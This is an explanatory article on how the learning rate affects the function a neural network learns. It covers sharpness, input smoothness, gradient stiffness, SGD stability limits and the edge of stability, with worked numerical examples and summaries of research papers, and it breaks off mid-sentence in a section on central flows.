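# How the learning rate shapes the function a neural network learns

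## What do learning rate, flatness, smoothness and stiffness mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the function's outputs match known answers on a set of examples. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. If it is too small, training takes impractically long; if it is too large, training diverges and the errors grow. Between those limits there is usually a range of rates that all reduce the errors on the training examples. The rate chosen within this range affects how fast the network trains, but it can also change which function the network learns, even when the starting weights and the examples are the same. Researchers have tried to work out what kind of function a larger rate favours, and their answers seem at first to conflict.

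### A training step

Write θ for the list of all the weights and f(x) for the network's output on an input x. Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, the loss L(θ). When the task is regression, which means predicting a number, the usual loss averages the squared errors over the n training examples, each an input xⱼ with a known answer yⱼ (its label):

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)²

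The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate. If the loss rises by 3 per unit increase in some weight, and η is 0.1, the step lowers that weight by 0.3. Some papers call η the step size, which is a little misleading because the distance moved also depends on the gradient.

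Full-batch gradient descent computes ∇L from every training example. With millions of examples, this takes a lot of computation, so most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch. The batch size is the number of examples in the batch. The average SGD step from a given point equals the full-batch step, but individual steps vary around it, and they vary more when the batch is small. The learning rate multiplies the whole step, including this variation. Adam, a popular variant, also has a learning rate, but it rescales each weight's step using a running record of that weight's past gradients.

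Large training runs rarely keep η fixed. They follow a learning-rate schedule, a plan for how η changes. Language models usually begin with a warmup, during which η climbs to its peak. The standard next phase was once cosine decay, in which η falls along half a cosine wave to a low value at a step fixed in advance. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a set of language models, explains that extending such a run changes the schedule, and that a copy of the model saved midway has already gone through part of the decay. Its developers instead used warmup–stable–decay, with 2,000 steps of warmup, a long stretch at the peak rate, and a decay only at the end. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), mainstream large projects now use this schedule, and the constant stretch often lasts weeks or months. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) report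 in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the decay usually ends between 0 and 10% of the peak. Their own runs peaked at 0.0003, so a decay to 10% finished at 0.00003. For most of a warmup–stable–decay run, η is constant, as much of the theory assumes.

### Many weight settings fit the same data

Many networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples. Such a network can often fit every training example exactly, which researchers call interpolation, and it can do so in many ways. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for a smooth network with p weights that predicts one number for each of n examples, the weight settings that fit exactly generally form a surface of dimension p − n. A million weights and 50,000 examples would give 950,000 dimensions. The training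 loss is zero everywhere on this surface, so it can't be used to choose between the points.

The points on that surface can differ a great deal on new data. The standard measure is the generalisation gap, which Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, define as the absolute difference between the expected loss on new data and the loss on the training data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recount the experiment that made the problem famous. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues took a standard set of images and replaced the labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly and, since there was nothing to learn, failed on new images. With the true labels the same networks did well on both. So a design that generalises well on real data is also able to memorise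 noise, and its capacity alone cannot explain why it generalises. The explanation has to involve which of the many exact fits training reaches. (Exact fits have an unavoidable cost when labels are noisy: if even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of cases, a classifier with no training errors has a gap of at least q.)

Regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others for reasons other than how well they fit the data. It is explicit when the designer writes it into the loss, for example as a penalty on large weights. Implicit regularisation comes from the training procedure. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, list stopping early, small batches and dropout (switching off random neurons during training) among its possible sources. The textbook example is linear regression with more coefficients than data points.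 Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, even though the loss doesn't penalise large coefficients. Rudoler and colleagues try to recover the implicit penalty in more complicated cases by measuring how weight updates differ from the gradient of the loss. Such a penalty may not always exist. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, cite work showing that no penalty on the weights reproduces implicit regularisation in general.

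The choice of training procedure can change the function a network learns even when its error scores barely change. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four network designs to forecast the volatility of S&P 500 shares under three update rules: SGD, Adam and Muon, a newer rule that works on whole weight matrices. Competing runs started from identical weights and saw the same data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, the resulting predictors were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than repeated runs of either rule alone. Predictions differed by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the size of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Each rule had its own tuned learning rate, so these results reflect the whole training procedure and don't isolate the effect of the learning rate. Mulayoff and colleagues tested the learning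 rate η by itself on a small network. They trained the network close to an exact fit and then tripled η. The loss jumped, came down again, and training ended at a different exact fit.

Large language models fit the overparameterised setting less well. Yano and colleagues estimate that compute-efficient training uses roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, and that recent production systems use hundreds to thousands. A network trained on that much text cannot memorise its data, so theorems that assume interpolation do not apply to it directly.

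### Hinges and knots

Much of the theory concerns one small network whose function fits on a sheet of graph paper. It takes a single number x, feeds it to k neurons in one hidden layer, and adds up the results:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₖ·ReLU(wₖx + bₖ) + c

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron contributes a hinge, a function that is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloped straight line on the other. The sum of the hinges is made of straight segments, and the points where its slope changes are called knots. Each neuron changes the slope by |a·w| at x = −b/w, so k neurons give at most k knots. Mulayoff and colleagues note that infinitely many such functions pass through all the data once there are at least as many neurons as data points.

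These four settings of the seven weights in a two-neuron network all fit the two training points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), exactly.

| Setting | Output at x = 1.5 | Slope change between the points | Sharpness | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: ReLU(x) | 1.5 | 0 | 6.9 | 0.95 |
| Rescaled: 10·ReLU(0.1x) | 1.5 | 0 | 344 | 0.95 |
| Split: 1.5 − ReLU(1.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 3.3 | 0.22 |
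| V-shaped: 2·ReLU(1.5 − x) + 4·ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 | 6 | 40.6 | 0.04 |

In the plain and rescaled settings, the second neuron is inactive. For positive inputs, the plain, rescaled and split settings compute the same line, f(x) = x. The function computed by the V-shaped setting falls to 0 halfway between the points, then rises again.

### Flatness: moving the weights

Flatness describes how much the loss changes when the weights move. It is measured with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. The Hessian's eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along different directions in weight space. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and a minimum with low sharpness is flat. Moving the weights a small distance δ from a minimum in the most sharply curved direction raises the loss by about half the sharpness times δ². In the example,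 a move of 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.0003 at the plain setting and by 0.017 at the rescaled one.

At an exact fit, the Hessian is the average, over the training points, of the matrix ∇f(xⱼ)∇f(xⱼ)ᵀ, where ∇f(xⱼ) is the gradient of the network's output at xⱼ with respect to the weights. Two training points can therefore produce at most two non-zero eigenvalues. The other five of the seven eigenvalues are zero in every row of the table and belong to directions along the surface of exact fits, as expected from Cooper's result.

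Sharpness is a property of the weights, and many weight settings can produce the same function. Multiplying a neuron's output weight by 10 and dividing its input weight by 10 doesn't change the function but, in the example, makes the minimum fifty times sharper. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, gives this as the reason naive measures of flatness are unreliable, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) cites a 2017 proof that such rescaling can make a flat minimum arbitrarily sharp. Any theorem that uses flatness to draw conclusions about the function has to account for this. Mulayoff and colleagues, and later Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, do so by counting a function as reachable by training if at least one of its weight settings is flat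 enough.

### Smoothness: moving the input

Input-space smoothness describes how the output, or its slope, changes as the input changes. It depends only on the function, so the plain, rescaled and split settings are equally smooth, and only the V-shaped one is rough.

In *Does SGD Implicitly Optimize for Smoothness?*, Volhejn and Lampert divide smoothness measures into first-order measures of how steep a function is and second-order measures of how much its slope changes. They compare the line f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 with a function that stays at 0 until the midpoint and then climbs at slope 2. Both have the same average steepness, but only the second function's slope changes.

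Volhejn and Lampert trained small ReLU networks to tell apart each of the 45 pairs of handwritten digits, then trained them again with an explicit penalty on roughness. With the penalty, the networks fit the data equally well but scored about 70% lower on the first-order measures, which track steepness, so SGD alone cannot have been minimising steepness. They scored only about 10% lower on the second-order measures, which track bending. This is consistent with SGD already favouring functions that bend little, though smoother fits may exist that the penalty did not reach. The theorems about learning rates in one dimension also concern bending, since they bound a weighted total of the slope changes.

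Flatness and smoothness are separate properties, but they are connected. The first layer multiplies the inputs x by the weights w, so changing either one changes the product w·x. Ma and Ying (2021) used this in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* to show that flat minima limit the size of the function's gradient with respect to its input.

### Stiffness: updating on one example

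Stiffness describes what a weight update made for one example does to the loss on another. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, define it as follows. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the loss on example 1 and example 2. Take a tiny step of size ε that improves example 1 alone, θ ← θ − εg₁. To first order, the loss on example 2 changes by

ΔL₂ = −ε g₁·g₂

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the loss on example 2 also falls, and the pair is stiff. If they are perpendicular, the loss on example 2 stays the same, and if they oppose each other, it rises. Fort and colleagues average either the sign of g₁·g₂ or the cosine of the angle between the gradients; the table gives the cosine.

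Both loss gradients are zero at an exact fit, so the table assumes that both labels rise slightly, which leaves both predictions slightly too low. In the plain setting, the output's gradient with respect to the active neuron's three weights and the constant c is (1, 1, 1, 1) at x = 1 and (2, 2, 1, 1) at x = 2. These gradients are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.95, so a step that raises the line at one point also raises it at the other. In the split setting, one neuron is active only to the left of 1.5 and the other only to the right. The constant c is then the only parameter that affects both points, and the cosine drops to 0.22, so each half of the line can move almost independently. The function is the same straight line and the minimum is flatter, but a gradient step on one example bends the line more easily.

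The puzzle about learning rates is that their effects on stiffness and smoothness seem to conflict. Fort and colleagues found in experiments that larger rates produce functions that respond more locally to updates and are easier to bend. Mulayoff and colleagues, Nacson and colleagues, and Qiao and colleagues proved that larger rates force the function to be smoother in networks with one hidden layer.

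## What did the stiffness experiments find about larger learning rates?

The claim that larger learning rates make a function easier to bend comes from one paper, *Stiffness*, whose two versions report opposite results. In the first version, released in 2019, Fort and colleagues report that under a larger learning rate, an update made for one example also helps examples further away. In the March 2020 revision, they report that it helps only nearer ones. The puzzle about bending and smoothness depends on the revised result.

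### From gradients to a critical length

The rule that a small step for example 1 changes the loss on example 2 by −ε g₁·g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the two loss gradients, comes from a Taylor expansion:

L₂(θ − εg₁) = L₂(θ) − ε g₁·g₂ + ½ε² g₁ᵀH₂g₁ + …

Here H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on example 2. When ε is tiny, the terms in ε² and beyond are negligible. Using example 1 in both places gives −ε|g₁|², which is always negative because the step goes downhill on that loss.

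We can check this with a two-weight model, f(x) = w·x, with both weights starting at zero and a loss of ½(f − y)². The inputs are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and both targets are 1. Both predictions start at 0, so both losses are 0.5. The gradient of the loss is (f − y)x, so g₁ = (−1, 0), g₂ = (−0.6, −0.8) and g₁·g₂ = 0.6. A gradient step on example 1 with ε = 0.1 moves the weights to (0.1, 0). The prediction on example 2 rises to 0.06, and its loss falls to ½(0.94)², or about 0.442. The formula predicts a drop of 0.06, and the actual drop is about 0.058. The ε² term accounts for the difference.

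Fort and colleagues define sign stiffness as the average sign of g₁·g₂, and cosine stiffness as the average cosine of the angle between the gradients. The pair above has a sign of 1 and a cosine of 0.6. If the target for example 2 were −1, g₂ would point the other way, the cosine would be −0.6, and the same step would raise the loss on example 2 to about 0.562. Stiffness therefore depends on the labels as well as the inputs.

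Fort and colleagues measure how far apart two inputs can be for an update on one to still help the other. They scale every input to length one and define the distance between two inputs as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so identical inputs are at distance 0, perpendicular inputs at 1 and opposite inputs at 2. They then fit a straight line to stiffness against distance and call the distance where it crosses zero the dynamical critical length, ξ. An update for one example tends to lower the loss on examples closer than ξ but doesn't consistently help those farther away.

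In the two-weight model, two inputs with the same target have a stiffness of one minus their distance, as long as both predictions are too low. Stiffness then falls linearly with distance, and ξ is 1. The learning rate cannot change this, because each gradient is always a multiple of its input. In a neural network, the gradient's direction also depends on the weights, so ξ can depend on which weights training reaches.

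A very rough function can have a large ξ, because ξ does not measure the distance over which the function's output varies. Fort and colleagues give the example of a function whose output swings rapidly from one input to the next, but whose loss falls on every input after a step on any one of them.

### The experiments

Fort and colleagues trained three kinds of network to classify images. The fully connected network had hidden layers of 500, 300 and 100 ReLU neurons, and the convolutional network had three layers of small filters that slide over the image. The largest was ResNet20, which has 20 layers and shortcut connections. None used batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's signals using the statistics of the current batch. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100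 classes). Fort and colleagues also measured stiffness in BERT, a language model, after fine-tuning it to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other.

The experiments used Adam with constant learning rates and a batch size of 32. At chosen points, the researchers froze the weights and computed the loss gradient separately for each image in a fixed subset of about 500 images for the ten-class tasks and about 3,000 for the hundred-class one. Some image pairs came from the training set, some from the validation set, and some combined one image from each. The mixed pairs are the most relevant to generalisation because they show whether a step on a training image lowers the loss on an unseen one. All three kinds of pair gave very similar results.

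Stiffness changes a lot during training. In a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a step on one image at first helped only images of the same class. Later it helped other classes too, presumably because the network had learned features that many classes share. Once the network began to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero, first between classes and later within them. Stiffness also disappeared when the network was trained on randomly permuted labels, which makes sense because a network can only memorise such labels one by one.

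Stiffness also reflected how classes were related. Fort and colleagues trained ResNet20 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, to about 60% accuracy on new images. The classes fall into groups of five related ones, which were not used in training. Pairs of images from two classes in the same group were stiffer than pairs from two arbitrary classes, though less stiff than pairs from a single class.

ξ changes during training, so a comparison of learning rates depends on when you measure it. A run with a larger rate may be further along after the same number of epochs (passes through the training data). Fort and colleagues compared five rates both after the same number of epochs and at the same training loss. Larger rates gave a smaller ξ in both comparisons.

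It is not clear how widely this holds, because neither the text nor the captions name the networks and datasets in the learning-rate comparison. The line fits that Fort and colleagues show come from a convolutional and a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Their introduction lists all four image datasets, ResNets and BERT right after the learning-rate claim, but that list covers the paper's findings as a whole, so the learning-rate result may rest on far fewer networks and datasets.

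In the first version, Fort and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST at several learning rates, stopping at the same training loss, and found the distance at which stiffness first reached zero. That distance grew with the learning rate, whether they measured it between the input images or between the network's internal representations of them. Stiffness between different classes was also higher at larger rates. They concluded that large rates favour general features and small rates favour details specific to one class.

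The 2019 version locates the zero where the measured curve first crosses the axis, while the 2020 version uses a fitted line. That could matter if the curve is noisy or bends. The networks may also differ, but this is hard to check because the revised comparison is unlabelled. At the least, the direction of the effect seems sensitive to choices that ought to be minor.

### How much the comparison can support

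Even if the revised result holds, it is narrower than the claim that larger learning rates make functions easier to bend. The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients, so a small ξ means that an update's benefit is local, not that a step of a given size changes the function more. Fort and colleagues also fitted ξ only to pairs from the same class, so it doesn't measure how an update affects other classes, where harm is more likely.

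The straight-line fit is crude. It is exact for the two-weight model, but stiffness in a trained network may not fall in a straight line. If stiffness drops quickly and then flattens out just above zero, the point where the fitted line crosses zero depends heavily on how many distant pairs the dataset contains.

Another complication is that the stiffness experiments used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so an Adam step for example 1 generally does not point along −g₁. Stiffness therefore describes what a plain gradient step would do to a network trained with Adam. The theorems about smoothness concern gradient descent and SGD, so they differ from the stiffness experiments in the training rule as well as in the property studied. Plain SGD might give the same trend in ξ, but the experiments cannot settle that.

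Fort and colleagues treat high stiffness as a sign that a network is learning features that generalise, and they show that stiffness collapses as overfitting sets in. In the revised paper, larger rates give a smaller ξ at the same training loss, which would then seem to be a bad sign for them. But practitioners usually credit larger rates with better results on new data. This conflict did not arise in the first version, where larger rates gave more stiffness, which Fort and colleagues read as regularisation.

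One possible explanation is that low stiffness can have more than one cause. A network that memorises individual examples will have gradients that point in unrelated directions, but so might a network that has learned to treat different kinds of input separately, which could be healthy. Some evidence supports this. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) uses "interference" to mean the effect of an update at one input on the output at others, and notes that to first order it is the same as gradient alignment. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) found that low interference was associated with a low generalisation gap in ordinary supervised learning with early stopping, but with a high gap in temporal difference learning, a reinforcement learning method in which a network's own later predictions serve as its training targets. If the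 link between interference and generalisation can change sign with the training method, a fall in ξ is not enough to tell whether a larger rate helps or hurts.

### Related measures

Several other groups have measured how updates carry over between examples, under different names. The closest relative of ξ is local elasticity. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, take one SGD step on an input x and compare how far the prediction moves at another input x′ with how far it moves at x:

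S(x, x′) = |change in f(x′)| / |change in f(x)|

They call a network locally elastic if this ratio is large for similar inputs and shrinks gradually as the inputs become less alike. On two synthetic datasets, they plotted the ratio against the distance between points, measured along the shape the data formed. In ReLU networks the correlations were −0.97 and −0.92, so an update had less effect on points further away. In linear networks of the same size the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14, and the ratio did not decline steadily with distance.

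He and Su also explain why ReLU matters. In a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, the ratio is roughly what a linear model would give, multiplied by the fraction of neurons active at x that are also active at x′, because a neuron that is inactive at x′ cannot pass the update on. The split two-neuron network described earlier is an extreme case, since each training point activates a different neuron and the two points share only the constant. If larger learning rates do shrink ξ, they may do so by leaving fewer neurons active at both of two distant inputs.

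The second example's label can change the sign of stiffness but does not affect the ratio, which depends only on predictions. He and Su tested the ratio by using it to group images. They trained a network to tell broad categories apart, such as mammals and vehicles, and recorded how each step on one mammal affected the predictions for the other mammals. Grouping the mammals by these ratios separated cats from dogs, although the network was not trained on those labels.

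Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, followed the ratio over whole training runs. In regression it was low and changed quickly at first, then settled at a higher value, so updates became less local during training. For classification they replaced the change in prediction with the change in predicted class probabilities. They found that an update on one image affected images of its own class more than images of other classes, and that the within-class value stayed fairly constant throughout training. Fort and colleagues, however, saw within-class stiffness collapse under overfitting. The two measures differ enough that both findings could be right. The mathematical results of Dan and colleagues assume gradient flow, the limit in which the learning rate shrinks to zero, so they don't show what a larger rate does.

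Another family of measures uses all the examples at once. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that networks generalise because gradients from similar examples add up. The total gradient is then strongest in directions that help many examples, so training moves mostly in those directions. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) measures this with coherence, the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of the individual examples' gradients. Coherence is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 1/n for n perpendicular gradients of equal length. The paper also criticises stiffness as hard to connect to what training does. That seems fair, since a training step adds gradients together, so longer ones count for more, while the sign and cosine versions of stiffness ignore length.

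*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion* (Sankararaman, De and colleagues, 2019) links gradient confusion to training speed. Confusion is high when the gradients of different examples can point in opposing directions, so that a step for one example undoes progress on another. Wider networks had less confusion and trained faster, while deeper networks had more confusion.

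The table shows how these measures differ in the two-weight model when both weights are zero and the target for example 1 is fixed at 1.

| Measure | What it compares | Both targets 1 | Second target −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine stiffness | Directions of the two loss gradients | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Local elasticity ratio | Changes in the two predictions after a step for example 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gradient coherence | Average gradient against the individual gradients | 0.8 | 0.2 |
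| Gradient confusion | How far the lowest gradient product falls below zero | 0 | 0.6 |

The link between gradient alignment and generalisation is looser than these ideas might suggest. In 2020, Chatterjee and Zielinski tracked coherence through training and found more evidence for the link, but they called it "complicated", as quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022).

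### Later work that varies the learning rate

No published study appears to have repeated the ξ comparison, although each of the original experiments took at most a few hours on a single GPU. Nor does any 2025 or 2026 study appear to measure local elasticity, coherence or confusion across a range of learning rates. The closest available test uses the tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the output's weight-gradients at pairs of examples. For squared-error loss and a single output, the product of two loss gradients splits into two parts:

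g₁·g₂ = (f₁ − y₁)(f₂ − y₂) × K(x₁, x₂)

The first part is the product of the two errors and K is the kernel entry, so stiffness depends on the errors as well as the kernel.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured how well this kernel aligns with the targets. Their score is yᵀKy/(|y|²‖K‖), where y lists the targets and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared kernel entries. When the targets are +1 and −1, the numerator adds the kernel entries for pairs in the same class and subtracts those for pairs in different classes. A high score means updates carry over mostly between examples with the same target. In the two-weight model, the score is 0.97 when the targets agree and 0.24 when they differ.

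Jiang and colleagues trained each network from the same starting weights at several learning rates, and stopped every run at roughly the same loss. They used full-batch gradient descent to train a linear network on synthetic data, and a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. In all three cases, larger rates gave a higher final score. Further experiments with SGD and with language transformers gave the same result.

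This fits poorly with the revised stiffness result. If larger rates concentrate the kernel on pairs from the same class, one would expect updates to reach further within a class, which would fit the 2019 version better. This does not refute the 2020 version, because the score doesn't account for distance or the errors, and examples with large gradients dominate it. The score can also rise because the kernel entries between classes shrink, even if those within classes stay the same. But the kernel result is better documented than the ξ comparison, and it is hard to read it as evidence that larger rates make updates more local.

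*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) tested which examples benefit from a larger learning rate. The researchers trained a fully connected network with full-batch gradient descent on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks. They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, correctly labelled images that they had pushed far from their class, and typical images with the wrong label. When the sharpness first reached 2/η, the threshold at which steps begin to overshoot, they split the run into two copies and halved the learning rate in one of them.

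The larger rate sped up learning on the distant and mislabelled images and slowed it on the typical and boundary ones. This trade-off largely disappeared when Kwag and colleagues moved the distant images equally far but each in its own random direction instead of a shared one. So, at least in this setting, the learning rate changes how progress on some examples relates to progress on others, though the effect weakened as the number of classes grew. Their measure compares each group's gradient with the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, so it does not give a value for ξ.

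*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the alignment between gradients at consecutive training steps breaks down rapidly as the learning rate approaches the edge of stability. Stiffness instead compares the gradients of two examples at the same step, so a network can lose alignment between steps while keeping it between examples. For instance, if every example's gradient reverses from one step to the next, the gradients at consecutive steps oppose each other, but the examples' gradients stay aligned with one another.

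## Why does a large learning rate rule out sharp minima?

The threshold 2/η, the sharpness above which each training step lands further from the minimum than the last, comes from a short calculation with a single weight. Suppose the loss is L(x) = ½λx², a parabola with its minimum at 0 and curvature λ. The gradient is λx, so a step of gradient descent gives

x ← x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which means λ must be below 2/η. Here is what happens when λ = 10 and training starts at x = 1, where the loss is 5:

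| η | Multiplier | x after one step | x after two steps | Distance after 20 steps | Loss after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.19 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 1.21 | 6.7 | 226 |

At η = 0.1 the first step lands exactly on the minimum. At η = 0.19 each step overshoots the minimum but ends slightly closer to it, and at η = 0.21 each step overshoots and ends slightly further away. The threshold is η = 0.2, where x would bounce between 1 and −1 forever.

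With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, with its eigenvalue in place of λ. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, so both distances shrink. At η = 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the weights move away from the minimum in the first direction while approaching it in the second. A single eigenvalue above 2/η is enough to drive the weights away, so the limit applies to the largest one, the sharpness. Directions along the surface of exact fits have eigenvalue 0 and multiplier 1, so a displacement along them neither grows nor shrinks.

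Very close to a minimum, the loss of a real network is approximately quadratic, so its gradient is approximately the Hessian times the displacement from the minimum. Linear stability analysis replaces the true loss with this quadratic approximation. Mulayoff and colleagues call a minimum linearly stable if training that starts within a small distance ε of it ends up, on average, no further than ε away. For full-batch gradient descent, a minimum is linearly stable exactly when its sharpness is at most 2/η. For SGD, they prove only that this condition is necessary.

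### Why small batches make the limit stricter

The limit also applies to SGD because its average step equals the full-batch step. If the full-batch displacement from the minimum grows, so does SGD's average displacement. But the average can shrink even while individual runs move further away on either side of the minimum.

Take two training examples whose losses have curvatures 5 and 15 and share a minimum at 0. The full-batch curvature is 10, as before. At η = 0.19, an SGD step on one random example multiplies x by either 0.05 or −1.85. The average multiplier is still −0.9, but the average of its square is 1.71, so the expected squared distance grows by 71% at every step. In general,

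average of (1 − ηλ_B)² = (1 − ηλ)² + η² × variance of λ_B

where λ_B is the curvature of the batch. The variance term is never negative, so it can only tighten the condition. In this example the limit on η falls from 0.2 to 0.16.

Wu, Ma and E introduced this way of thinking about neural networks in 2018. The review *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) explains that SGD can settle only at a minimum that is flat and whose curvature also varies little between examples. It describes a network that was trained almost to completion on Fashion-MNIST with full-batch gradient descent and then switched to SGD. The weights left the minimum they had been approaching, which was stable for gradient descent but not for SGD, and settled at another with a slightly lower test error.

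Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for the expected squared distance to stay bounded. They proved that reducing the batch size never raises the largest stable learning rate. This limit is the same as for a procedure that takes a single-example step with a probability of about one over the batch size, and a full-batch step otherwise. At moderate batch sizes it is therefore close to the full-batch limit. For noisier training, *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues must be at most 2/η, which can be a much tighter constraint than one on the largest eigenvalue alone.

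The argument above depends on measuring stability by the average squared distance from the minimum. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) instead counts a minimum as stable if SGD converges to it with positive probability, which can give a different answer. At η = 0.21, full-batch gradient descent diverges in the two-example case, while SGD's multipliers are −0.05 and −2.15. One step on each example shrinks the distance to about a tenth, so almost every run converges. The average squared distance still grows, because a few runs draw the steeper example many times in a row. On a real loss, such a run could leave the valley for good, which is a reason to prefer the stricter definition based on average squared distance.

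### Sharpness rises until it reaches the limit

The calculation shows which minima training cannot settle in, but not whether training comes near the limit. Cohen and colleagues found that it usually does. They trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images using full-batch gradient descent, with a learning rate so low that the limit, 2/η, was 600. The sharpness rose throughout training, apart from a brief dip at the start. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

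At η = 0.01, the sharpness of the same network reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, by a growing amount, as they would on a parabola. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. It then came back down, whereas on a parabola it would have kept growing. The loss went on falling, with many small rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

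They also showed that the learning rate was holding the sharpness down. In one run they waited until the sharpness had levelled off at 200 and then cut η from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near 300.

Keeping sharpness below the limit throughout training is possible but slow. When a VGG, a standard convolutional network, was trained on CIFAR-10 with infinitesimally small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit all the way, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the limit is only 12.5, training took 329 steps.

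Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening, and it doesn't always happen. Cohen and colleagues saw less of it in wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* varied the learning rate over seven orders of magnitude, for ten optimisers without Adam-style rescaling, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096. After 200,000 steps, the runs with the lowest rates were less sharp than at the start. Runs in a middle range sharpened, and only those with the highest rates reached the edge of stability. Below the edge, all ten optimisers followed almost the same path once their learning rates were put on a common scale.

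### Why training does not blow up at the edge

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the bouncing stops itself. Write S for the sharpness, x for the displacement along the most sharply curved direction, and y for the amount by which S exceeds 2/η. The multiplier 1 − ηS is then −(1 + ηy), so

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

A displacement of x adds about ½Sx² to the loss. This extra loss is smaller where the valley is wider, so gradient descent on it also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. The larger the bounces, the stronger this effect:

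y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's own gradient. Together the two equations produce a cycle:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by about ηα per step.
2. Once it passes 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows. With η = 0.1 and a sharpness of 21, each bounce is 10% larger than the last.
3. When x exceeds √(2α/β), the bounces lower the sharpness faster than ordinary descent raises it, and the sharpness starts to fall.
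4. Below 2/η the bounces shrink until they no longer matter, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

The equations resemble the model of predators and prey, in which plentiful prey let the predators multiply, and the predators then reduce the prey. The cycle does not die out in this simplified version. Meanwhile, the weights keep making progress in all the other directions. Damian and colleagues proved that, under conditions they checked on standard networks, gradient descent stays close to the path of a procedure that minimises the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. They assumed that only one eigenvalue is at the limit and that progressive sharpening continues, so their theory explains why the sharpness stops at 2/η but not why it rises.

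### Central flows and the origin of the edge

Real networks often have several eigenvalues at the limit, and the bounces then interact in ways that are hard to follow. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this by averaging the bounces out. With one eigenvalue at the limit, the smoothed path obeys

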